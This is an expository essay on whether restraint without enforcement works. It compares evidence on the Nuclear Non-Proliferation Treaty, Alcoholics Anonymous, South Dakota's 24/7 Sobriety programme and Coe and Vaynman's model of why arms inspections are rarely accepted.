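Bressler's companion CSIS essay, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, describes several routes into the treaty. Some states never wanted the bomb and gladly promised not to build it in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Others wanted it but joined because allies pressed them or because they feared becoming outcasts. In others, one government joined and a later one regretted it but could not expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. The treaty restrains only states that wanted the bomb at some point. Those states have good reason to pretend they never did, so a list of members does not show how many of them there are.

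Of 13 statistical studies that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed, six found less proliferation among members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The findings differ partly because so few countries have sought nuclear weapons that recoding a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion. The programmes are secret, so historians disagree about when some of them began and ended.

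In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for selection, using data for 1970 to 2000. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the treaty in each year and used that probability as a stand-in for its willingness to commit. They then matched observations of members and non-members that were similar in this probability and in other ways. In the matched sample, the estimated probability that a state would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members, nearly six times the 1.14 per cent for members.

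That is a much larger gap, in relative terms, than any of the studies found for the currency rules. Fuhrmann and Lupu also calculated that an unmeasured difference between the groups would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of the result. But large unmeasured differences are plausible. Two states may look equally likely to ratify while one secretly plans to build a bomb, and that plan would affect both whether it joined and what it did next. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, counted five competing explanations: national security, international pressure, global norms, the benefits a treaty offers and domestic politics. Scholars have not settled which matter most, so any model of willingness to ratify may leave out something important.

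American pressure may have led states both to join the treaty and to forgo nuclear weapons. Bell et al. (2023) describe how the United States persuaded reluctant states to sign and imposed heavy penalties on states that pursued the bomb. If the same pressure did both, comparing members with non-members would overstate the treaty's effect. But the effects of the treaty and the pressure are hard to separate, because membership may have made the pressure more effective.

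The CSIS essay accepts Fuhrmann and Lupu's study as the most credible statistical answer so far, but suggests that the question may be "fundamentally unidentified". The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke use this term for questions that no method can answer with the available data. A fair test would need states that joined or stayed out of a treaty by chance, and there are none.

Matching also misses any effect a treaty has on both members and non-members, because it only compares the two groups while the treaty exists. If a state outside the treaty gives up the bomb because its rival has joined, the treaty has worked. But the comparison includes that state among the non-members that showed restraint, which makes membership look less useful.

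In *Compliance*, a chapter of his book *Signing Away the Bomb*, Jeffrey Kaplow (2022) argues that members of the nuclear nonproliferation regime are willing to comply only as long as others do. Because governments can't be sure what other members are doing, they judge by the regime's recent record. They are more likely to comply after years with few violations, and more likely to cheat when cheating has been widespread. Kaplow found support for this in Japan's repeated reconsideration of nuclear weapons and in statistical tests on members' weapons programmes. An earlier working paper, Kaplow (2013), predicted that the record would matter most where a state's gain from complying depends heavily on whether others comply, as it does between military rivals.

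The chapter *Membership* (2022) applies similar reasoning to decisions to join, with Australia and Switzerland as examples. It argues that states hesitate to give up nuclear weapons unless they expect others to do the same, so signs that the regime works bring in more members. Many scholars of international organisations instead expect a trade-off between how much a treaty demands and how many members it attracts. If Kaplow is right, the treaty itself creates some of the willingness to sign, and a statistical method that treats this willingness as pre-existing will remove some of the effect it is meant to measure.

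Hidden motives and American pressure could make the treaty's effect look larger than it was, and reassurance among rivals could make it look smaller, so the figures of 6.65 and 1.14 per cent are better evidence that the treaty restrained some states than of how many it restrained.

### What sorting is good for

Even a treaty that changes no state's intentions can help the states that want to stop a weapon from spreading. In the example above, 20 of the 120 states wanted the weapon. Suppose an intelligence agency can examine only 20 states closely. If it picks them at random, it will find on average about three that want the weapon. If it examines the 20 that refused to sign, it will find ten, about three times as many.

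A treaty can separate states that want a weapon from those that don't only if signing is harder for the first group. If signing were equally easy for all, every state would sign, and membership would be no guide to a state's intentions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty meets this condition to some extent because members without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, which inconvenience an honest government but could expose one with something to hide. Inspections also help to identify such governments after they have joined. Bressler argues that although the treaty can't enforce itself, governments learn from it when and where to use sanctions or force. A state that obstructs inspectors, or leaves as North Korea did, attracts attention that it might otherwise have escaped.

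Other governments seem to use this information. Kaplow (2015) found that which nuclear treaties a state has joined affects how likely others are to take costly action against it if it seeks the bomb. Sorting can therefore constrain states, since a state that expects such action has a reason to hold back.

But a membership list can also mislead. In the example, half the states that wanted the weapon had signed, so an agency that watched only outsiders would miss them. Iraq was a member under inspection when coalition forces discovered its secret weapons programme in 1991, and experts later concluded that the country might have been less than a year from its first nuclear test. Members also gain access to civilian nuclear technology, and Kaplow found that membership makes a state better able to build a bomb quickly if it changes its mind. The book's *Conclusion* warns that confidence in the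 regime could create a false sense of security.

Knowing which states are unwilling to sign is also of limited use if nobody is prepared to act on it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. When India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998, the United States imposed economic sanctions on both, then waived nearly all of them before the end of the year.

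## What does Alcoholics Anonymous show about rules without enforcement?

Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) is a fellowship of people who help one another to stop drinking. It began in the United States in 1935 and now has more than two million members in 180 countries, according to *Alcoholics anonymous and recovery in Türkiye*. AA has rules, but nobody in it can punish a member for breaking them. The most important rule is not to drink, which members have already found very hard. States that sign treaties also promise restraint without a police force to enforce it, so we could learn something about treaties from how well AA works, if states are enough like drinkers for the comparison to hold.

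### How AA governs itself

Anyone who wants to stop drinking can join Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), which charges no fees and keeps no list of members. Members follow the Twelve Steps, a programme of recovery that starts with admitting that they are powerless over alcohol. Groups follow the Twelve Traditions, a set of principles for running a group. Each group manages its own affairs. A small one elects a secretary, and a larger one elects a rotating committee. Voluntary contributions pay for an office in New York, but the office can't tell the groups what to do. AA's *Twelve Steps and Twelve Traditions*, a collection of essays by the co-founder Bill W., describes AA as both a democracy and "a benign anarchy".

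The Alcoholics Anonymous essay *Tradition Nine* reports that groups and committees often tried to give orders and always failed. Some groups expelled members, who came back to meetings anyway. Committees told members to stop spending time on people who kept relapsing, and the members replied that this was none of the committee's business. Staff in New York learned to write that a group was at "perfect liberty" to handle a matter as it pleased, and then to mention what most other groups had found helpful.

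Members still have a strong reason to follow the programme, because drinking harms them. According to the essay, a member who doesn't follow the Steps as best he can "almost certainly signs his own death warrant", and nobody in authority inflicts his decline as a penalty. A group that strays too far from the Traditions can also fall apart. The claim about members is too strong, since plenty of people stop drinking with other kinds of treatment. But the essay is right that AA can do without punishment because a member who breaks the rules suffers much of the harm himself.

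AA has informal ways of dealing with misconduct. Hoffmann (2002) visited AA meetings for a dissertation, *Communal Individualism*, and found that members responded to bad behaviour with tolerance, advice, humour, criticism or avoidance, and in rare cases called the police. The harsher responses fell mostly on people who had not been sober for long and had few ties to the group. Newer members usually tolerated misbehaviour by veterans. By the game theorists' broad definition, AA therefore has a little enforcement. But members decide how much contact to have with AA, so anyone who dislikes the criticism can stay away.

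### Does AA work for people who choose it?

People who go to AA often do better than people who don't, but this may be another selection effect. *The Role of Mutual-Help Groups in Extending the Framework of Treatment* describes a study that followed problem drinkers for 16 years. After one year and after three, half of those who had chosen AA alone were abstinent, compared with about a quarter of those who had chosen formal treatment. By the eighth year, the figure for formal treatment had risen to 46 per cent. The drinkers chose their own treatment, so the early gap may only reflect differences between the two groups.

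Researchers can't run an ordinary randomised trial of AA, because they can't bar people from free meetings open to everyone. Instead, they randomly assign some patients to a therapy that encourages them to attend AA and others to a different therapy. In 2020, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reviewed these trials and some non-randomised studies in *Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) and other 12-step programs for alcohol use disorder*. The review covers 27 studies with 10,565 participants and excludes studies of people who had no choice about taking part.

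The clearest result comes from two trials with 1,936 participants, which compared therapy that promotes AA, delivered from a standard manual, with treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. After a year, patients in the AA-oriented therapy were 1.21 times as likely to have stayed continuously abstinent (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.42). The advantage persisted at two and three years, and Cochrane rated the evidence for it as highly certain. The therapies looked similar on other measures, including how much patients drank on the days they drank and how many problems their drinking caused. AA also appeared to be cheaper, with four of five economic studies finding substantial savings in healthcare costs.

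The physician Richard Saitz thought this was weaker support for AA than it appeared. In *Are Alcoholics Anonymous and Other 12-step Programs Effective for Alcohol Use Disorder?*, he gave the main result as 42 per cent of patients abstinent in AA-oriented therapy and 35 per cent in other treatments. He noted that the findings of effectiveness came from just over 3,000 people, not 10,000, and that the trials tested professional therapy that promotes AA, not AA itself. Cochrane's reviewers also judged 11 of the 27 studies to be at high risk of selection bias. However, the gap of seven percentage points would probably be larger if AA-oriented therapy were compared with no treatment instead of other treatments.

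In 2014, Humphreys, Blodgett and Wagner tried to isolate the effect of the meetings themselves, in a re-analysis that Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Estimating the efficacy of Alcoholics Anonymous without self-selection bias* describes. Their method relies on patients whose attendance depends on which therapy they happen to get. The Incidental Economist's *Alcoholics Anonymous and the Challenge of Evidence-Based Medicine* gives an imaginary example in which half the patients receive the treatment whichever group they are in, a quarter never receive it, and the remaining quarter receive it only if assigned to it.

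In the AA case, 75 per cent of the patients who get encouragement attend meetings, compared with 50 per cent of the others. Suppose 40 per cent of the first group and 35 per cent of the second become abstinent. Encouragement was assigned at random, so differences in motivation shouldn't explain the 5-point gap. If encouragement works only by getting people to meetings, the whole gap must come from the quarter of patients whose attendance changed. For them, attending raised the chance of abstinence by 5/0.25 = 20 percentage points.

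Humphreys and his colleagues pooled data from five trials with 1,582 patients. Therapy that promoted AA raised attendance from 6 to 16 per cent of days over 15 months. At three months, two extra meetings a week led to about 3.3 more days without drinking per month, and the effect was slightly larger at 15 months. A sixth trial, of 774 patients who had just finished intensive treatment, found no significant effect. Those patients were already going to many meetings, so extra ones may have made little difference.

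The method fails if the therapy helps patients in some way other than by sending them to meetings. As Drug and Alcohol Findings points out, patients who respond well to the therapy may both attend more and drink less, and the calculation would then attribute the therapy's effect to AA. Two earlier studies that corrected for selection in other ways reached opposite results. In one, patients who attended AA after hospital treatment were almost four times as likely to be abstinent, but the correction reduced this to 1.7 times, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other, which followed drinkers who had no professional treatment, the correction doubled AA's apparent effect, perhaps because people with the worst problems were the most likely to go. Selection can therefore hide a benefit as well as create a false one. It could hide a treaty's benefit if the states most tempted by a weapon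 were the ones that others pressed hardest to join.

Together, the studies suggest that AA modestly helps people who are willing to try it, at least in the United States, where most of the research took place. A trial in England increased attendance at similar groups without a significant effect on abstinence, but it was too small to be conclusive.

### When attendance is compulsory

Employers sometimes order workers with a drinking problem to attend AA. Walsh, Hingson and Merrigan (1991) tested this by randomly assigning 227 workers to one of three programmes. The team's later paper, *A randomized trial of alternative treatments for problem drinking employees* (Walsh, Hingson and colleagues, 1992), reports that the first group had to begin with three weeks in hospital, the second only had to attend AA meetings, and the third could choose a treatment.

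All three groups improved over the next two years, and they did not differ significantly in how well they did their jobs. But Walsh and colleagues found significant differences at several points on seven of the twelve measures of drinking and drug use, with the hospital group doing best and the AA group worst. In the AA group, 63 per cent needed further treatment in hospital, compared with 38 per cent of those who had a choice and 23 per cent of the hospital group. Because of these later stays, inpatient treatment for the AA and choice groups cost on average only 10 per cent less than for the hospital group.

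The experiment shows that an order to attend AA meetings was a poor substitute for three weeks of hospital treatment. It doesn't show that compulsion made AA less effective, because nobody was assigned to voluntary AA and the group that did best was also under compulsion. Similarly, a 1999 review summarised by Drug and Alcohol Findings found that in three randomised trials, people forced to attend AA did no better, and possibly worse, than people sent to professional treatment or left to find their own way. In almost all the non-randomised studies, people chose whether to attend, and those who attended had better results. The three trials had serious flaws, and there are so few trials of this kind that the review probably includes Walsh's study.

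An employer can make someone attend an AA meeting but can't make them want to stop drinking, and AA offers little to a person who doesn't want to stop. Outsiders who press a reluctant government into signing a treaty may have the same difficulty, because a treaty that consists mostly of advice and mutual support will do little to restrain that government. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such a member must also accept inspections.

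### Enforced abstinence in South Dakota

South Dakota compelled people to stay sober rather than to attend meetings. In 2004 the state's attorney general, Larry Long, proposed a programme called 24/7 Sobriety for people arrested again for drink-driving. As a condition of bail, they had to take a breath test every morning and evening. Anyone who failed or skipped a test went to jail at once, usually for a day or two. The pilot began in five counties, and a 2007 law let judges order anyone they believed had an alcohol problem to take part.

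In ordinary probation, by contrast, courts often act only after a serious violation or a series of minor ones, and the punishment may come weeks or months later. *Efficacy of Frequent Monitoring With Swift, Certain, and Modest Sanctions for Violations* (Kilmer, Nicosia and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity, and that people who abuse alcohol are especially inclined to value the present over the future.

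A penalty deters more when it is quick and certain. If a person's discount factor is 0.5 per week, a penalty that arrives in four weeks must be 16 times as large as one that arrives today to deter them equally. In the arms dilemma, the fine of 3 outweighs the gain of 2 from arming, but it deters a state only if the chance of having to pay is above two-thirds. If only one breach in ten led to a fine, the fine would have to be more than 20.

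By the end of 2010, more than 17,000 of the state's roughly 825,000 residents had taken part. They passed 99.3 per cent of about 3.7 million breath tests. This rate somewhat overstates compliance, because alcohol leaves the body quickly. A 160-pound man who has five drinks in two hours will probably register zero eight hours later, so a participant could drink after the evening test and still pass in the morning. Kilmer and colleagues accept that participants sometimes drank on days with clean tests, and take the results as a sign of less heavy drinking.

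Counties adopted the programme at different times, so the study compared the change in arrests in counties that had adopted it with the change over the same period in counties that had not. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between counties and any trend that affected the whole state. It also avoids comparing participants with other offenders, whom judges may have kept out of the programme for a reason. Repeat arrests for drink-driving fell by 12 per cent (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 21), and arrests for domestic violence fell by 9 per cent. First-time arrests for drink-driving did not fall, so the programme doesn't seem to have deterred people who weren't in it. The evidence on traffic accidents was mixed.

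The 12 per cent is an average for whole counties, including many repeat offenders who never took part. A later study by Midgette and Kilmer examined the records of more than 16,000 people arrested for a second or third drink-driving offence. Maryland Today's *Constant Testing, Instant Punishment Lowers DUI Repeats, UMD Research Shows* reports that participants were about half as likely as others to be arrested again or lose their probation within a year. The reduction shrank to 35 per cent after two years and 26 per cent after three.

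South Dakota's programme shows that enforcement can change the behaviour of people who have not volunteered, even when the penalty isn't severe. It also shows how much enforcement depends on having someone in charge. The state could summon people twice a day, give them tests whose results were hard to dispute, and lock them up without fearing retaliation. A government can do something similar to a company on its own territory, but it can't force a rival government to submit to regular testing.

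### Whom a breach hurts

AA and arms treaties both call for restraint, but breaking the rule has very different results. Suppose a member of AA gets a payoff of 3 from staying sober and 1 from drinking, whatever anyone else does. The payoffs for two members are shown below, with member A's first in each cell.

| | B stays sober | B drinks |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays sober** | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
| **A drinks** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

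A does better to stay sober whatever B does, and B's relapse doesn't change A's payoff. In practice, B's relapse might discourage A or leave A with one fewer person to call when tempted to drink. But even if it lowered A's payoff from sobriety to 2.5, A would still do better sober.

In the arms dilemma, by contrast, a state gains by breaking the rules, and its breach makes restraint dangerous for the other side. Either of these can cause trouble on its own. In the milder version of the game, a state is worse off if it arms against a peaceful rival, but fear can still lead both sides to arm. Rules without enforcement can therefore fail even when a weapon is bad for the state that builds it. AA can manage without enforcement partly because one member's drinking poses little threat to another's sobriety.

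Drinking does hurt other people, including families and anyone on the road with a drunk driver, and in those cases governments don't rely on AA. South Dakota left ordinary drinkers alone and jailed people whose drinking had led to an arrest. The state used force roughly when a drinker became a danger to others, and most of the arms treaty breaches that people worry about are well past that point.

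Few writers have connected AA with relations between states. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1971) came closest, in *The Cybernetics of "Self"*. He called a relationship symmetrical if more of a behaviour on one side provokes more of it on the other, and gave arms races as an example. He thought many alcoholics were in this kind of contest with the bottle. They tried to prove they could resist it, succeeded for a while, lost the sense of challenge and took a drink. AA's first step ends the contest by having them admit that they can't win. Bateson believed that the rest of the world, which still thought in terms of "nation versus nation", had much to learn from AA.

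Bateson didn't propose running treaties on AA's principles, and his argument suggests that doing so could be risky. In a symmetrical arms race, he wrote, a nation works harder when it thinks its rival is stronger and relaxes when it thinks its rival is weaker. But if the nation wants to dominate, a weak rival encourages it to attack. A drinker can safely give up the contest because a bottle can't take advantage of him. For a state, giving up is safe only if its rival would relax in response, and the state may not know whether it would. Bateson also didn't test his theory. He drew on AA's publications and a small number of patients, and feared that he had not helped any of those patients.

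A commentary from Foreign Policy In Focus, *nuclear weapons are a gift from god*, uses the comparison more loosely. It likens the United States and the Soviet Union after the Second World War to two drunks who have stopped drinking but still carry strong spirits in their pockets in case they need them. The image conveys the risk of relying on nuclear weapons for safety. But a superpower that scrapped its arsenal alone would still face the other's, whereas either drunk would be better off pouring his bottle away whatever the other did.

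### When a state resembles the drinker

A state resembles a member of AA when it judges that a weapon is bad for it whatever its rivals do and wants help giving it up. Landmines are the clearest example. In a country that doesn't fear invasion, old mines mostly kill its own farmers and children. Its government gains by clearing them even if no other country does, but it may lack the money and the experts. It needs much the same things from a treaty as a drinker needs from AA: practical help and the company of others who have done it. The managerial school's remedies suit such a state well, and threats would add little.

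A commitment can also help. A drinker who wants to stop but expects to be tempted on Friday night may clear the alcohol out of the house. Governments can have a similar problem, because their members disagree and are eventually replaced. A president who opposes a nuclear weapon may distrust the generals, or the party likely to win the next election. Joining a treaty and admitting inspectors makes it harder for them to start a programme later, even if no rival threatens anything.

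Whether a government follows a rule without enforcement depends on its own judgment, which may be wrong. According to Bateson, AA sees little hope for a drinker until he has "hit bottom", meaning that some disaster has convinced him he can't go on. A crisis may occasionally convince governments in the same way. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and within a year they had agreed on a hot line and a partial ban on nuclear tests. But they went on building missiles. A government that expects to win a race will keep racing even if winning would ruin it. So it matters whether governments believe the claim in *The Hopium Wars*, an essay on AI, that racing to build the most powerful systems is a "suicide race" in which both sides lose.

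A state that willingly gave up a weapon can also come to want it again. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that persuading a government it would be safer without nuclear weapons is "virtually impossible" if its reasons for building them persist. It points to the Baltic states' departure from the landmine ban. Their view of Russia had changed, though mines were still as dangerous to civilians as before. A sober member of AA has no comparable reason to start drinking again when a neighbour drinks.

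AA can take members at their word and welcome them back after every relapse more easily than a treaty organization can. A member who drinks in secret and claims to be sober mainly harms himself, and takes only some time and sympathy from the others. A state that arms in secret gains from the restraint of everyone who believes it, so the other members need to know whether it is telling the truth.

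## Can cheating be detected at a price states will accept?

States rarely agree to arms inspections, even though unrestricted inspections can show that a government is keeping an agreement and inspectors cost far less than an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also discover a country's weaknesses, which its rivals could exploit in a war. If no level of inspection reveals enough to satisfy one side while keeping the other safe, both will go on arming when both would gain from a deal.

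### Deals that need no inspectors

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, A and B, that divide something of value in each period. B can pay to try to develop a new weapon, and if it fails, it can try again in the next period. A tries to find out whether B is doing this. Without a deal, B keeps trying, and A either tolerates it or takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or building its own weapons. Under a deal, A gives B a larger share in return for not trying to develop the weapon. If A catches B cheating, both go back to what they would have had without a deal.

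Suppose A has only its own spies and satellites to rely on. A deal can then hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Coe and Vaynman give no numerical example, so the values below are purely illustrative, though they meet the model's assumptions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor for payoffs in the next period | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period | 0.1 |
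| k | Cost to B of one attempt | 0.1 |
| S | Surplus: what A and B together gain from the deal, compared with having none | 2 |
| G | What B gains from being armed, compared with being caught | 6 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | To be found |

The right side of the condition is B's temptation to cheat, the expected gain from one attempt minus its cost. The left side is the most that B can expect to lose. A will never give B more than the whole surplus, because A would then be better off without a deal. B loses this reward if the attempt fails and A detects it, or if the attempt succeeds, since B will then reveal the weapon to demand better terms.

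These values fit, for example, a prize worth 1 in each period, or 20 in total when δ is 0.95. A conflict would leave A with 14 and B with 4 and destroy the other 2. Once armed, B could expect 10. The left side of the condition is then 0.19 + 1.71τ and the right side is 0.57 − 0.1 = 0.47, so τ must be at least 0.28/1.71, or about 0.16.

If the chance of detection is 16 per cent a period and B keeps trying to arm, it will succeed before A catches it about two times in five. B still has no incentive to cheat, because it gives up its reward whether it succeeds or is caught. But the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises quickly if the weapon is more valuable or easier to build.

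| Change from the example | Lowest τ at which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| Gain from being armed is 10, not 6 | 0.39 |
| Chance of success is 0.2 a period, not 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Surplus from the deal is 3, not 2 | 0.07 |

A country with an advanced nuclear industry therefore needs closer watching than one starting from nothing. A ban on nuclear weapons also needs closer watching than a limit of a hundred, because the first few secret bombs change the balance of power much more than a few beyond the hundred. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that the monitoring state never mistakes compliance for cheating. They say occasional false alarms would not change their results much, but frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain.

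### When inspectors see too much

If A's own intelligence is not good enough, B can admit inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors learned only whether B was cheating, the two states could always find a level of inspection that supported a deal, however tempting the weapon. This result assumes that periods are short, so that B can make only a little progress before A responds. In the example, if B had more than about a 35 per cent chance of success in a single period, it would cheat even if A were certain to notice.

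Real inspectors learn other things too, which limits what B can safely show them. B can always expel the inspectors and try to arm openly, which in the example is worth about 4.5 to it. A deal must give B at least that much, so A can get at most 15.5 of the 20. If the inspectors' discoveries would let A get 16 from a conflict instead of 14, A would rather attack than keep any deal that B would accept. B can foresee this, so it keeps the inspectors out.

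Smaller leaks also mean that inspectors have to be better at catching cheats to make up for what else they reveal. Suppose inspections raise A's result from a conflict to 15 and leave B's at 4. Fighting would then destroy only 1, so the surplus from the deal falls from 2 to 1, and the required chance of detection rises from 0.16 to 0.44.

How bad the trade-off is depends largely on what else is near the weapon. To check a ban on producing enriched uranium or plutonium, inspectors would visit a few large plants, which a civilian company may own. To check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they would need to look for small workshops on military bases, where the work can look like tests of ordinary explosives. This search would expose far more of the country's defences, and inspectors would be less sure whether the country was complying.

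### Iraq had little left to hide

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out inspections. Iraq had to prove that it had complied, as the Arms Control Association notes, and the Council tied the lifting of economic sanctions to disarmament. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, Iraq secretly destroyed its banned weapons that summer. But it kept hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one until a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected in 1995. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

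Iraq continued to obstruct inspectors after that, and Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the trade-off. Iraq still had the scientists to restart its programmes, and American intelligence had missed much of its nuclear work before the war, so only very intrusive inspections could have reassured Washington. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived there. The Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes, also protected Saddam himself. In recordings that later came to light, Saddam and his officials discussed whether admitting inspectors would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed visits almost exclusively at sites tied to his security.

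Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. In 2002 US intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing them. Iraq had concealed so much in the past that the lack of direct evidence did not reassure the agencies. Saddam felt that the United States must already know the state of his programmes, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). An American-led coalition invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

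Fear of espionage was probably not Iraq's only reason. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that both new admissions and continued denial made an end to the sanctions less likely. Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates. Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but Iraqi officials kept behaving as if they had something to hide. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of how outsiders put pressure on Iraq, rates the assurances Iraq received from 1996 to 1998 as barely credible. If Iraq expected the sanctions to continue whatever it revealed, it had little reason to take risks for the inspectors, even without spies among them.

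Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The first claim is plausible, but the second assumes that the United States invaded mainly because of the weapons. Historians still disagree about why it invaded (Stieb 2023, *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*). One school holds that the Bush administration feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and another that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, better inspections might not have prevented the war.

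The episode also made later inspections harder to negotiate. The Intercept (2015) argued that American misuse of UNSCOM gave Iran a legitimate reason to refuse short-notice inspections. UNSCOM was supposed to be a neutral third party that reported cheating and kept everything else confidential. An inspection body can do that job only if the inspected state believes that its enemies have not infiltrated the body.

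### Battleships between the wars

In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers agreed to limit their navies but not their armies or air forces. The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited battleships, aircraft carriers and smaller warships. Neither provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one. This meant a navy could not hide a violation large enough to change the balance of power. Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, however, which helps explain how Japan and Italy got away with their oversized cruisers.

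Armies and air forces were much harder to watch. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with this. The Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even the French, who tended to be strict, admitted that it had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any wider agreement.

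Britain refused inspection because it feared revealing its weakness, not because it planned to cheat. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and the French would have learned that it could not. The United States similarly worried that Japan might learn how weak its defenses in the Philippines were.

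Another possible explanation is that governments chose to limit the weapons most useful for attack. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in conference transcripts and internal British and American papers. Each delegation tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive. The trade-off better explains why the powers limited ships but not aircraft, though it doesn't explain why the naval limits collapsed in the mid-1930s, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to political change in Germany and Japan.

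### What satellites could count

In 1951 the CIA advised that thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would expose more American secrets. It recommended limiting inspections, although it thought only thorough ones could ensure full Soviet disclosure. The Soviet Union usually refused inspectors on its own territory. In 1959 it accepted them in Antarctica, where they posed no threat to its military secrets, so it probably did not object to inspections on principle.

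In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. The United States demanded extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected and American officials privately disliked. By the early 1970s, American satellites could reliably count missile launchers, and the United States stopped asking for inspectors. The satellites could not detect missiles inside their silos, so the 1972 SALT agreement limited silos and submarines rather than the missiles themselves. A limit on launchers was less useful, but each side could check it from space.

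Better satellites could have helped to make an agreement possible, but so could two other changes. First, Soviet long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched both from similar pads, sometimes using the same boosters. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that by about 1970 it kept the missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Second, the Soviet Union had caught up. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in an online appendix to their article that a freeze in 1964 would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States.

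The INF treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because the intermediate-range missiles it banned were small and travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". It reconsidered when officials realised that Soviet inspectors could then demand to see American stealth technology, or commercial sites such as the factory that made Froot Loops cereal.

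The most difficult site was a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two had identical first stages and looked alike from outside, so American engineers proposed an X-ray sensor at the factory exit to measure the second stage. Inspectors could then identify which missile was leaving without learning how the SS-25 worked. The Soviets remained nervous, and later complained that the device was recording images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

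Soviet leaders had meanwhile come to believe that inspections would do little damage to Soviet power. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. Political leaders overruled him. They thought the generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment.

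Governments aren't always honest about why they reject inspections, which weakens this evidence. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad. The internal documents are more trustworthy, but most are American or British. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. The stakes are therefore high, but we can't tell from this figure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

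### Why some technologies are harder to limit

Almost every weapon uses technology that also has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine how much this complicates arms control. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. If the two look alike, a treaty needs more intrusive inspections. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is in wide use, inspectors checking on one weapon will see many unrelated military and commercial secrets.

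| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, aircraft, artillery: deals that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft since about 1970: almost no deals |

Nuclear technology is hard to monitor, but the problem turned out to be manageable. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been almost impossible to check without inspectors. However, nuclear plants usually stand apart from other industry and from ordinary military forces, so inspectors learn little else. In 1967 West Germany feared that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear know-how. It still accepted inspections, partly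 because they would show the Soviets that it was not building a bomb and so give them less reason to attack.

Anti-satellite weapons fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where a technology is widespread and its military uses are hard to tell apart from its civilian ones. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The superpowers tried to ban these weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, which Washington insisted was civilian. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might expose some of its most sensitive secrets.

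The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979 while their talks on satellites were making no progress, so hostility alone doesn't explain why the satellite talks failed. But the Reagan administration's plans for missile defence gave it another reason to avoid restrictions in space.

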